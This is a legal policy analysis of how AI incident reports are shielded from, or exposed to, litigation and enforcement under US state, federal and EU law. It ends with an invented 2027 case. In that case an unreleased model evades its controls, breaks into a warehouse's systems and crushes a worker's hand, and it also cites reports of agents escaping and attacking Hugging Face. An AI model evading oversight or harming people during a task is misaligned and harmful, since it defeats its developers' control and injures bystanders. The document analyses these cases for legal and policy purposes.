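Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths that a medical device may have caused. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360i(b)(3), nobody can use such a report in a civil action between private parties unless the person or facility that made it knew that the information was false. This protection covers reports by individual employees as well as by the facility, so if a nurse truthfully reports a faulty infusion pump, a patient who sues her or the hospital cannot use the report as evidence.

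Device manufacturers must report too, but that clause does not cover them. Courts have disagreed about whether patients can use a manufacturer's reports to prove that it knew of a defect. Protecting hospitals but not manufacturers makes sense if the aim is to get candid reports from those who only witness failures. An AI developer that reports on its own model is in the manufacturer's position, so this law gives little support for protecting it as a hospital is protected.

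Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), no part of a report that the National Transportation Safety Board writes about an accident can serve as evidence in a suit for damages arising from it. The Board's regulations apply this bar to its own findings, including probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. After an air crash, a passenger's family can therefore rely on the investigators' account of what the aircraft did, but must hire experts to prove why it crashed. If a legislature adopted GovAI's recommendation of independent investigations after serious AI incidents, it could make the same distinction between findings and factual reports, which would leave injured people with a reliable account of the facts.

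CIRCIA's evidence clause is broader than either of these. It bars the company's report from any trial or hearing in the country, along with drafts and other records the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it. All the company's other records remain open to litigants.

### Enforcement and admissions

CIRCIA also forbids federal, state and local governments to regulate a company using information obtained solely from its report. This restriction does not apply to a government body that lets companies file the CIRCIA report in place of the one it requires. If a company does not report and CISA subpoenas it, the company loses much of the protection, because CISA can then pass what it learns to regulators or prosecutors.

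American pilots have an older protection of this kind. They can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Under FAA policy, a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty even if the agency learns of the violation some other way.

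Enforcement clauses usually leave regulators free to act on evidence they find themselves. Use immunity in criminal cases is stronger, because it also covers evidence investigators derive from a compelled statement.

Under the no-admission clause in federal drug and device law, 21 U.S.C. § 379v, a company's safety report does not necessarily mean that the company thinks its product caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did. The clause does not keep the report out of court, since American courts generally let a litigant use an opponent's own statements as evidence. It only helps the company explain that it reported as a precaution. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity similarly provides that the "mere act of notification" does not increase a company's liability.

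Of the five clauses, this one disadvantages injured people the least, because a jury can still read the report. It also suits short deadlines, because a first report may get the cause wrong.

### When another law already requires the record

Legal protection for a report can fail if a different law requires the company to create the same information. This happened to hospitals under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to outside experts called patient safety organizations, and makes that material privileged in federal and state courts. It does not protect medical records or information that exists separately from the hospital's safety reporting system.

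In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who had died after spinal surgery asked for a nurse's report on the operation. The hospital had kept the report in its safety system. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover a report that state regulations required the hospital to make.

Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court softened this rule. A hospital can keep the contents of its safety system secret if it separately produces whatever state law requires. If it has not, a judge can read the protected files and release the information that the missing reports should have contained.

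Florida went further. Since 2004 its constitution has given patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". The family of Marie Charles, who had suffered a severe neurological injury in a hospital, requested such records, and the hospital claimed the federal privilege for many of them. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family because Florida law already required the hospital to create and keep these records, so the hospital could not make them secret by putting them in its safety system. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review either *Tibbs* or *Charles*.

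Courts have upheld the privilege where hospitals kept reports for a patient safety organization separate from their other records. In *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), an Illinois appeals court protected incident reports that a hospital had prepared solely for such an organization.

An AI laboratory would face the same problem as the hospitals if Congress created a shielded federal reporting channel and California kept its own law. Suppose a laboratory writes the root-cause analysis that its SB 53 framework promises and attaches it to a federal report. The other company whose servers the agent damaged could probably still obtain the analysis from the laboratory's files, because the laboratory did not write it only for the federal regulator. If the laboratory instead skipped the analysis and put its findings only in the federal report, a judge following *Clouse* might read the report to recover them.

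### State and European AI laws

SB 53 does little to limit how a report may be used beyond exempting some documents from the California Public Records Act. According to the section on incident reports, as Counsel Stack reproduced it in May 2026, the exemption covers developers' incident reports, their summaries of the risks from internal use, and whistleblower reports from covered employees.

The Attorney General and Cal OES may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The section does not require them to consider the consequences for an engineer whose mistake a report describes, and it does not limit what recipients do with the reports. A federal agency that receives a report must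 answer FOIA requests for it, and California's exemption does not apply to those requests. The agency could probably withhold much of the report as confidential business information, but it would have to justify doing so.

The section contains no other protection. A company suing a laboratory can ask it for its copy of the incident report, and the exemption from public records requests is not a ground for refusing. The report would be good evidence because it must state why the incident qualifies, which may amount to saying that the developer lost control of its model and someone died. California courts, like federal courts, let litigants use an opponent's own statements as evidence. The Legislature could have restricted this use, as it did for drivers' accident reports.

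New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's SB 53. A version of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California's law does. Like SB 53, both laws therefore probably exempt incident reports from public records requests but leave litigants free to use them.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the act, and Article 55 applies this to serious incident reports. The act does not stop the AI Office from using a provider's report to fine the provider. It also has no rule like the one in NIS2 that notifying does not in itself increase the notifier's liability, and no rule that keeps reports out of national courts.

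The Code of Practice does not bind courts, so it cannot fill these gaps. The gaps will soon matter more because the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

### The federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas sponsored in June, is the only AI proposal that would protect reports as broadly as CIRCIA does. It would require developers of certain powerful models to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. Reportable events include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, attempted theft of weights, and near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious.

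In return, the bill would exempt the information from FOIA and state and local disclosure laws, and it would preserve attorney-client privilege, work-product protection and trade secrets. Nobody could use the report, or material the developer created solely to prepare it, against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments could not use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. These limits would still apply if Commerce shared the information with the FBI or another agency.

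Agencies could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer would also remain liable for the incident if someone could prove its liability from information "obtained independently of the report". That phrase could cause a lot of litigation. If a regulator first hears of an escaped agent from the developer's report and then subpoenas the logs, the developer will argue that the logs were not obtained independently. The regulator will answer that the logs existed before the report and that any investigator could have asked for them. Prosecutors face a similar argument when they charge someone who has given a statement under immunity.

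Moran's bill protects the developer but not its staff. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet could be sued or prosecuted, and nothing in the bill would keep the company's report out of evidence. CIRCIA's evidence clause applies whoever the defendant is, and the medical device law expressly covers individuals. Moran's bill could cover staff too with a few more words.

The bill's secrecy rules would bind the agencies that receive information, but not Congress. The Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report, within 48 hours if it involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from liability for what they say in debate.

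In July Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, a report under the AI Incident Reporting Act could not be used as the basis for a fine over the incident, but the exception for public safety might let the department use it to support a shutdown order. A shutdown would be a greater threat to a large laboratory than a fine, and no enforcement clause could sensibly rule it out.

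The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up a confidential channel for reporting to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and only officials with a specific need to know could read the reports. State attorneys general, who could sue developers that broke the bill's reporting and transparency rules, could opt in to receive the reports. The reporting section has no clause on waiver, evidence or enforcement.

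The FOIA exemption in the July text covers the work of licensed outside evaluators, not incident reports. It refers to FOIA without citing the paragraph that exemptions enacted since 2009 must cite. A court would probably still apply the exemption because Congress's instruction is clear, but a requester could challenge it. The evaluators, but not the developers, would also get near-total immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models the evaluators assessed.

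Representative Lori Trahan has since announced a revised version that would keep stronger state laws, which the July text would have overridden. On November 26 Broadband Breakfast reported that she had published a summary but not yet the text.

| Law or bill | Secret from the public? | Privilege kept? | Barred as evidence? | Enforcement limited? | Not an admission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (cyberattacks) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clause |
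| SB 53 | Yes, but the state can share reports | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably, as in SB 53 | Probably no clause | Probably no clause | Probably no clause | Probably no clause |
| EU AI Act | Authorities must protect confidential information | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, in cases against the developer | Yes, with exceptions for safety | No clause |
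| FRONTIER Act, July text | Confidential channel, but no express FOIA exemption for incident reports | None in the reporting section | None in the reporting section | None in the reporting section | None in the reporting section |

How two other proposals would treat reports is less clear. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act and mentions no limits on the use of incident reports in any of the three.

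Both designs would make the question more pressing. A regulator that must approve each model cannot reasonably ignore what it learned from an incident report about the last one, so a broad enforcement clause would fit badly into MONITOR. Under SAFE, evaluators working in the company's offices might see lawyers' memos that nobody had meant to submit, the situation that led Congress to protect banks. SAFE would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a regime Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. This liability would give injured companies more reason to want the reports and developers more reason to say little in them.

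A federal shield could also change what California receives. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting law as a substitute if its standards are equivalent or stricter, even if that law sends no reports to California. If Congress passed Moran's bill and Cal OES designated it, a laboratory could choose to report only to Commerce. The federal shield would cover that report, and a litigant would have no California report to request. Without the designation, the laboratory would have to report to both governments, and a litigant could request the California report.

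### Should AI laws have a stronger shield?

GovAI's September brief recommends piloting safe harbors, which legally protect companies that report, to encourage candid and early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), which predates the current laws, also proposed protecting developers from liability that arose from taking part in a reporting scheme, because they would otherwise be reluctant to disclose anything that increased their legal exposure.

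Some evidence from other industries suggests that protection encourages reporting. Pilots and other aviation staff send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year. In a 2019 survey by the inspector general of the U.S. health department, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 80% of those said that its feedback had helped them prevent further harm. But both schemes are voluntary, and the hospitals were judging a service they had chosen to use. Because SB 53 already penalizes large developers that fail to report, a shield there would mainly have to improve what the reports contain, and California's brief form leaves plenty of room for that.

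The main objection to shielding reports is that it takes evidence away from people injured in an incident, though how much depends on the clause. An evidence clause like CIRCIA's excludes the report but leaves the logs, the engineers' messages and the engineers' testimony under oath. That is a tolerable loss if the logs still exist. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve, and a safe harbor without that rule would deprive injured people of much more evidence.

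Secrecy can harm victims more than an evidence clause does, because people cannot sue over an incident they never hear about or whose cause they cannot trace. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, companies breached by rogue agents, and government evaluators. A company whose files an unknown agent has deleted may not know which laboratory to ask. From 2027 Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but its anonymized, aggregated information will not help that company. Data-breach laws address this problem by requiring companies to notify the people affected. An AI law could combine a secret report to the regulator with a short notice telling each victim what happened and whose model was responsible.

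Shields are easiest to justify for near misses, which GovAI also wants developers to report. Nobody has been harmed, so no claimant loses evidence, and a developer has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing event that nobody else noticed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing a repeat of past harms among the uses of incident reports, and reports of near misses can help prevent the first harm. A pilot could therefore start with near misses. It could borrow the medical device law's exception for reports the author knew to be false, and end after a fixed period unless the reports proved more detailed than those filed without protection.

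Even that pilot would have a drawback later. If an agent escaped through a weakness the developer had reported as a near miss a year earlier, the injured company would badly want that report, because it would show that the developer knew about the weakness. Under CIRCIA's "sole purpose" wording, the company could still request the engineers' messages and test results from the time of the near miss. Without the report, it would have to prove the developer's knowledge from those records and the testimony of whoever first noticed the problem.

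## One AI incident, document by document

The incident in this section is invented. It takes place in March 2027, after New York's RAISE Act has taken effect, and the laws described so far are assumed not to have changed.

A large frontier developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model on servers in New York. The model evades its controls, breaks into the computers of a warehouse in Oakland and starts a conveyor belt, which crushes a worker's hand. Both states treat a loss of control that causes bodily injury as a critical safety incident. According to the act's text from the New York State Senate, New York's reporting duty covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the servers had been in California, the developer might have had to report only there.

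The incident produces seven documents:

- On Monday, March 8, the warehouse calls. The engineer who ran the test finds the logs and shuts the model down. The engineer then posts in a staff channel that the model had probed the network a week earlier and that they had taken this for a harmless bug.
- That afternoon the engineer emails the laboratory's general counsel, and nobody else, to explain what happened and ask whether the laboratory must report it.
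- On Wednesday outside lawyers interview the engineer and take notes. The general counsel has hired them because she expects the worker to sue.
- On Thursday morning the laboratory files its report with New York.
- On March 22 it files with California.
- In April the engineer helps the safety team write a root-cause report, which the laboratory's published framework promises after every critical safety incident.

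New York's 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The laboratory learned enough on Monday from the warehouse's call and the logs. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so they end on March 23 at the earliest. If the model had still been running and endangering people, both states would have required the laboratory to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

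The table assumes that the California Attorney General investigates and that the worker sues the laboratory in a California court. It uses the Attorney General as the example of a regulator because Cal OES cannot demand anything beyond the filing.

| Document | Can the Attorney General get it? | Can a prosecutor? | Can the worker? | Usable against the company? | Usable against the engineer? | How certain? |
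|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settled |
| Staff channel post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a California court may limit what it can prove | Yes | Access is settled, use against the company is less so |
| Email to the general counsel | No | No | No | Only if the company waives privilege | Only if the company waives privilege | Fairly certain |
| Interview notes | No | No | No | Only if the company waives its protections | Only if the company waives its protections | Fairly certain |
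| Root-cause report | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes, except perhaps the recommended fixes | Mainly the engineer's own statements | No court has ruled on an AI case |
| New York filing | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the company | Yes | Doubtful | Probable, but New York can still make rules |
| California filing | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the company | Yes | Doubtful | Probable |

### The logs and the staff post

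The logs record events, and no lawyer asked for them, so neither privilege nor work-product protection applies. They belong to the company, so the engineer cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that they are incriminating. The engineer wrote the staff post before any lawyer was involved, and all three outsiders can obtain it.

The post is harder to use in court. Federal courts generally admit an employee's statement about their own work as evidence against the employer, but California normally requires the company to have authorized the employee to speak for it. The laboratory could object if the worker offered the post to prove that the model had probed the network a week earlier. The worker could overcome this objection by calling the engineer as a witness, because California lets a jury rely on the post if it contradicts the engineer's testimony. The logs may also be enough to prove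 the probing.

The post is easier to use as evidence of when the laboratory knew about the incident. If the laboratory had filed a week late, New York's Attorney General could cite the post's timestamp and seek a penalty.

The post is the engineer's own statement if it is used against them, and nobody compelled it. But a prosecutor would struggle to find a crime, because the worker survived and the engineer never meant the model to break into anything. Deleting the post on Tuesday would put the engineer at much more serious risk. The worker could also sue the engineer personally, though California generally makes employers cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

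### The email and the interview notes

The engineer wrote the email to get legal advice for the company and sent it only to the company's lawyer, so it should meet the primary-purpose test almost anywhere in the United States. In the worker's suit, the judge could not order the laboratory to hand over the email just to check whether it was privileged. The interview notes also have work-product protection, because the lawyers made them expecting the worker to sue. Privilege would not protect a request for help with a crime, such as an email asking how to get rid of the post.

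Both protections belong to the company, so the engineer cannot stop it from giving the notes to prosecutors. The engineer would almost certainly have no *Garrity* immunity either, because a private employer required the interview and no official directed it.

The worker's lawyer can also question the engineer under oath about the same events. The engineer may refuse to answer if a truthful answer could help convict them of a crime, and a California jury is not allowed to hold the refusal against them.

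### The root-cause report and the filings

The laboratory had promised a root-cause report before anyone was hurt. Its position is close to that of Capital One, which had to hand over its breach report because it had arranged to receive one before the breach. The worker can probably obtain the report, but California does not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs made after an accident. The laboratory would ask the judge to remove the recommended fixes and might argue, less convincingly, that the rule also covers the analysis of the cause. A prosecutor using the report against the engineer would probably have to call the colleagues who wrote the rest of it to testify.

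Both states exempt the filings from public records requests, and New York also exempts copies that its office sends to other agencies. The worker can still ask the laboratory for its copy. Neither SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), nor the reporting section of New York's act has a clause on privilege or on the use of reports as evidence. The worker could therefore use the laboratory's own statement that it lost control of its model and someone was hurt.

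New York's act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it leaves existing remedies in place, so the worker would sue for negligence. The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible. The laboratory might blame the warehouse's poor security, but blaming its own engineer would help much less, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work.

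The two filings may contradict each other. On Thursday the laboratory might tell New York that it had no warning, because nobody drafting the form had seen the staff post. By March 22 its lawyers have learned of the post and tell California about the probing. The New York act lets the laboratory amend its first report, and it should do so before the worker's lawyer compares the two filings.

New York's filing may also become longer. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, while the agency in charge in California has no such general power. If the department required an explanation of the cause, the filing would contain much more that the worker could use. DWT also warns that both state laws could be targets of President Trump's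 order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.

### How long access can take

An outsider entitled to a document may still have trouble getting it. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena in late September. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that when the state sued in November, it alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. By that account, the state had not received the logs or the staff messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

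The missing material matters to the state's case. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. Staff messages from those weeks would be an obvious way to test both accounts, and the engineer's post would do the same for the injured worker.

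### What the employer can do with the documents

The laboratory already has all seven documents and could discipline the engineer for ignoring the probing. SB 53 might not protect the engineer, because one crushed hand makes the incident reportable but does not by itself show a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The engineer could argue that a model able to take over industrial machinery might injure many more people next time.

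If SB 53 did apply, the engineer could ask a court for a temporary order stopping the retaliation. The judge would have to consider whether the laboratory's conduct might deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order would stay in effect during an appeal.

### If the law obliged the engineer to report

If California required any engineer who witnessed a loss of control to report it personally to Cal OES and explain the cause, and fined those who stayed silent, the engineer's report would be an eighth document. Emailing the general counsel would not satisfy the requirement unless the statute allowed it.

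Under *Byers*, the state could probably demand the engineer's name and the bare fact that the model had escaped. The engineer could probably refuse to include the admission about the earlier probing, because it could help prove a crime, but would have to claim the privilege against self-incrimination on the form. If the statute granted use immunity, the engineer would have to include the admission.

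The immunity would not help the company, and it would not normally stop the worker from using the report in a civil suit against the engineer. The new duty would not make the engineer a state agent, since they would be reporting what they already knew. The seven original documents would keep their status, although a prosecutor would have to show that any evidence against the engineer came from the logs or another independent source. The status of the compelled explanation is the least certain part of this scenario, because *Byers* concerned only a driver's name and address.

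### If the state chose which accounts to search

Suppose the logs show that the model exchanged messages with four customer accounts during its escape. An official at the Attorney General's office gives the laboratory the four account names and asks it to read the conversations and report back. The staff who read them are probably state agents, because the government requested the search and is waiting for the results.

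The four customers could object. If prosecutors charged one of them with helping the model, that customer could ask a court to exclude the conversations, and *Chatrie* would support the claim that they were private. The laboratory and the engineer could not object on the customers' behalf, but the engineer could object if one of the accounts was the engineer's private account.

The original documents all keep their status. The status of the interview notes would change only if the official also told the laboratory to question the engineer and specified what to ask. That would resemble Deutsche Bank's investigation in *Connolly*, and the engineer could claim *Garrity* protection.

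Both problems are easy to avoid. The official could get a warrant for the accounts, or the laboratory could search them on its own initiative. Even after an unlawful search, the Attorney General could probably use the conversations in a civil case.

### If the lawyers commissioned a second report

The outside lawyers could hire a security firm to advise whether the laboratory's precautions were reasonable and how much of the worker's injury the model caused. The worker probably could not get that report, just as plaintiffs did not get the opinion that Capital One's legal department had commissioned from the accounting firm for litigation. The worker would still be able to get the root-cause report.

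Under the federal breach cases, having the root-cause report would help the laboratory protect the second report. But those cases would not bind the California judge, who would apply the state's work-product rules. Those rules absolutely protect a lawyer's written impressions and opinions. The judge can order disclosure of other material if withholding it would unfairly prejudice the worker.

That exception could apply to the results of any tests the firm had run on a version of the model that the laboratory has since retired. The protection would also weaken if the engineer wrote both reports, or if the laboratory sent the second to everyone working on the repair.

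### If the filing included the lawyers' memo

On Wednesday night, the outside lawyers send the general counsel a memo that quotes the engineer's admission about the probing. An employee hurrying to meet New York's deadline attaches the memo to the filing. The effect on attorney-client privilege depends on whether the employee meant to attach it.

If the disclosure was deliberate and the employee had authority to file, the laboratory has probably waived privilege over the memo. The worker or a prosecutor could then demand it, and New York's office could pass it to the state's Attorney General. California's waiver rule applies to the communication disclosed, so the rest of the interview notes would probably stay protected. The federal rule limiting how far a waiver extends may not apply, because New York's office is not a federal agency.

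An accidental attachment would probably not waive privilege in California, but the laboratory should ask for the memo back as soon as it notices.

A deliberate disclosure hurts the engineer most. Before the disclosure, the admission was in a privileged email and the lawyers' notes, as well as in the staff post. If the engineer had never written the post, the memo would give prosecutors their only written record of the admission. To use the admission at trial, prosecutors would probably have to call the lawyer who heard it. The company would have lost its privilege, so the engineer could not rely on it to keep the lawyer silent.

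### If the law had a full reporting shield

A full shield in both states would bar the worker and the Attorney General from using the two filings against the laboratory. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty for failing to file. If the laboratory had attached the lawyers' memo, the memo would remain privileged.

The logs, the staff post and the root-cause report would stay available, because the laboratory did not create any of them solely to report to the regulator. The worker could not use the laboratory's written statement that it had lost control of the model, and would have to prove the loss of control from the logs and the engineer's testimony. That should be possible here because the logs survive, but it would be much harder if the laboratory had kept poor records.

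The engineer would benefit only if the shield covered individuals, which the AI Incident Reporting Act would not do.

A shield in only one state would achieve little, because the worker could request the filing made to the other. If both states accepted a federal report in place of their own, the developer would send nothing to California but would still have to send New York a copy. Congress would have to make clear that a federal shield covered that copy.
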